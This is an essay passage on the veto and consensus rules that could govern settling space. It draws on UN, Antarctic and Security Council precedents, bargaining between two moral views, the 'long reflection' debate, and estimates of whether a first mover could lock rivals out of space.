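The UN's space committee also works by consensus. It produced the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to claim territory in space, and four more treaties by 1979, but none since. The space lawyer Steer, in *Why current space race could turn fatal*, compares the 1967 treaty to a constitution, whose broad principles need detailed rules, and thinks international politics makes those rules hard to agree on. Meanwhile, countries write their own rules. In 2015 the United States gave its companies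 the right to own what they mine from an asteroid, though not the asteroid itself. Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* says this plainly circumvented the committee.

| Case | What one member can block | What happens meanwhile | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Sejm | Any law | Taxes stay low and the army weak | Neighbouring powers |
| Security Council | Joint action | Each country acts alone | Strong countries and their allies |
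| Antarctic mining | Lifting the ban | Nobody mines | Opponents of mining |
| Antarctic fishing | New restrictions | Boats keep fishing | Fishing countries |
| UN space committee | New treaties | Launches and mining plans go ahead | Countries with rockets |

The space committee is the closest precedent for settling other galaxies. Its consensus rule favours settlers, because people who hold S could use it to block a treaty but not a launch.

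### Narrower vetoes

A veto can be limited to certain choices. If S's holders could block only populations without safeguards, T's holders could fill all of space with a safeguarded population, which scores 0.9 on T and −0.1 on S. That is also the Nash solution when each side starts with half. This outcome gives S's holders much less than a full veto would, but much more than no veto. The parties would have to agree on what counts as a safeguard, just as they would for a welfare floor. By contrast, France and Mexico have proposed naming cases where vetoes should not be used, asking the permanent members of the Security Council to refrain when the Council is trying to stop mass atrocities.

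Each party could instead have a fixed number of vetoes. In most American federal trials for serious crimes, for example, the defence may reject ten possible jurors without giving a reason, and the prosecution may reject six. Suppose space consists of ten equal regions and each veto lets S's holders keep one empty. With three vetoes, they leave T's holders seven regions, for scores of 0.7 on T and −0.7 on S. Both sides would rather have safeguards everywhere, so S's holders could offer not to use their vetoes in return for safeguards. This deal is better for both sides if S's holders have any number of vetoes from two to eight. The regions would need to be fixed beforehand, or T's holders could use up the vetoes by proposing settlements they didn't want.

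A supermajority rule takes the veto away from individuals and gives it to any group above a certain size. If a launch needs 80% of the votes, people with a suffering-focused view can stop it if they hold a quarter of the votes but not if they hold 5%, however terrible they consider it. This reduces holding out but leaves the smallest minorities with no protection.

Vetoes can also be temporary. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. A temporary veto gives people time to notice a mistake or offer a compromise, and S's holders could not use one to keep space empty for ever. But if a protection expires and renewing it takes unanimity, any member can end it by refusing to renew it, as happened with the krill rule. The Antarctic mining ban avoids this because it has no expiry date, though people often say it ends in 2048. From then on a member can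 ask for a conference to review the ban, but a change would still need the consent of every country that was a voting member in 1991.

Finally, a rule could require a party to give something up each time it uses a veto. This would discourage people from blocking things they hardly mind, but what they give up has to be something they value for itself. Suppose S's holders had to give T's holders one unit of their own empty space for each unit they blocked. T's holders would settle that unit, so S's holders would gain nothing. Any such rule also favours rich objectors over poor ones who care just as much.

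### A long reflection

Some writers want humanity to resolve its moral questions before it settles space. William MacAskill, who introduced the idea of a "long reflection" in 2018, imagined that ten billion people might debate these questions for 10,000 years, or even a million. Waiting that long would lose only a small proportion of the galaxies we could reach. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one in five billion of them out of reach each year, or about four out of 20 billion. A reflection of 10,000 years would lose two in a million, and one of a million years would lose 0.02%.

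In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling our local supercluster of galaxies if it makes an existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely. He calculates that about 10¹⁴ potential human lives are lost for each second of delay, even if all the settlers are biological.

For T's holders, the risk that a civilisation destroys itself during the delay may matter more than the physical loss of galaxies. If a civilisation on one planet had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying itself each century, it would have a 9.5% chance of doing so in 10,000 years. That is a far greater expected loss to T's holders than the galaxies. On S, the delay is no loss, since the galaxies stay empty. T's holders could therefore accept a short pause that ends on a fixed date, but they would have good reason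 to refuse one that S's holders could extend.

Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, says that people in the field now take seriously the idea that the reflection might last only weeks or months, because advanced AI could do the thinking so quickly. He believes this confuses learning, in which people come to hold more accurate beliefs, with what he calls becoming, in which they change what they value. AI can speed up learning, but it can do much less to speed up becoming. An AI might tell someone that after more reflection they would value a certain crystalline structure above everything else. Hearing this would not make them value it. They would still have to go through the experiences that could change their mind, which takes something like a human lifetime.

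Suppose an AI predicted that S's holders would drop their veto after a century of reflection. If Torges is right, T's holders could not treat that prediction as consent to launch today. A different method of reflection might also give a different prediction, and he thinks no method has a special claim to be the right one.

Waiting may not bring agreement. Forethought compares people's moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, which may be why they broadly agree today. They also agree now on things like health and wealth, which serve almost any goal, and those agreements will matter less when everyone has plenty of both. Reflection should still settle disputes that rest on factual mistakes, such as whether a particular kind of mind can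 suffer. But if moral views do diverge, a rule that nobody may leave until everyone agrees would get harder to satisfy every century.

### Parties that don't wait

A pause also has to hold against anyone who wants to get ahead. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes what might happen in a free-for-all, where anyone can keep whatever they seize and defend. Settlers might burn through the resources of whole stars to make their probes slightly faster, and the race would favour groups that care only about acquiring more. Forethought is unsure how much settlers could waste this way.

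Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, ask whether the first country to industrialise space could keep rivals out. It could peacefully occupy the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a rival space industry worth about $1 trillion, which is too little to stop a determined rival. The first country could also use force, with weapons in orbit that destroy rockets as they take off. They estimate that such a system would cost $150–390 billion, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years, which the United States could afford.

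Rivals could launch many rockets at once, attack the weapons or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues give about a 5% chance that shutting others out would let the first mover dominate everyone else completely. They give about an 85% chance that an early start would bring a large lead that a rich rival could still close, and a 10% chance that space would reflect the balance of power on Earth.

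If the 5% case came true, the first mover would have the only effective veto. It could enforce an agreed pause on everyone else or exempt itself. According to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), SpaceX's Starship rocket could soon give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. Parrack expects the United States to build the means of shutting rivals out but not to use them. Holders of T and S in other countries would then depend on that restraint, whatever the formal rule said about their consent.
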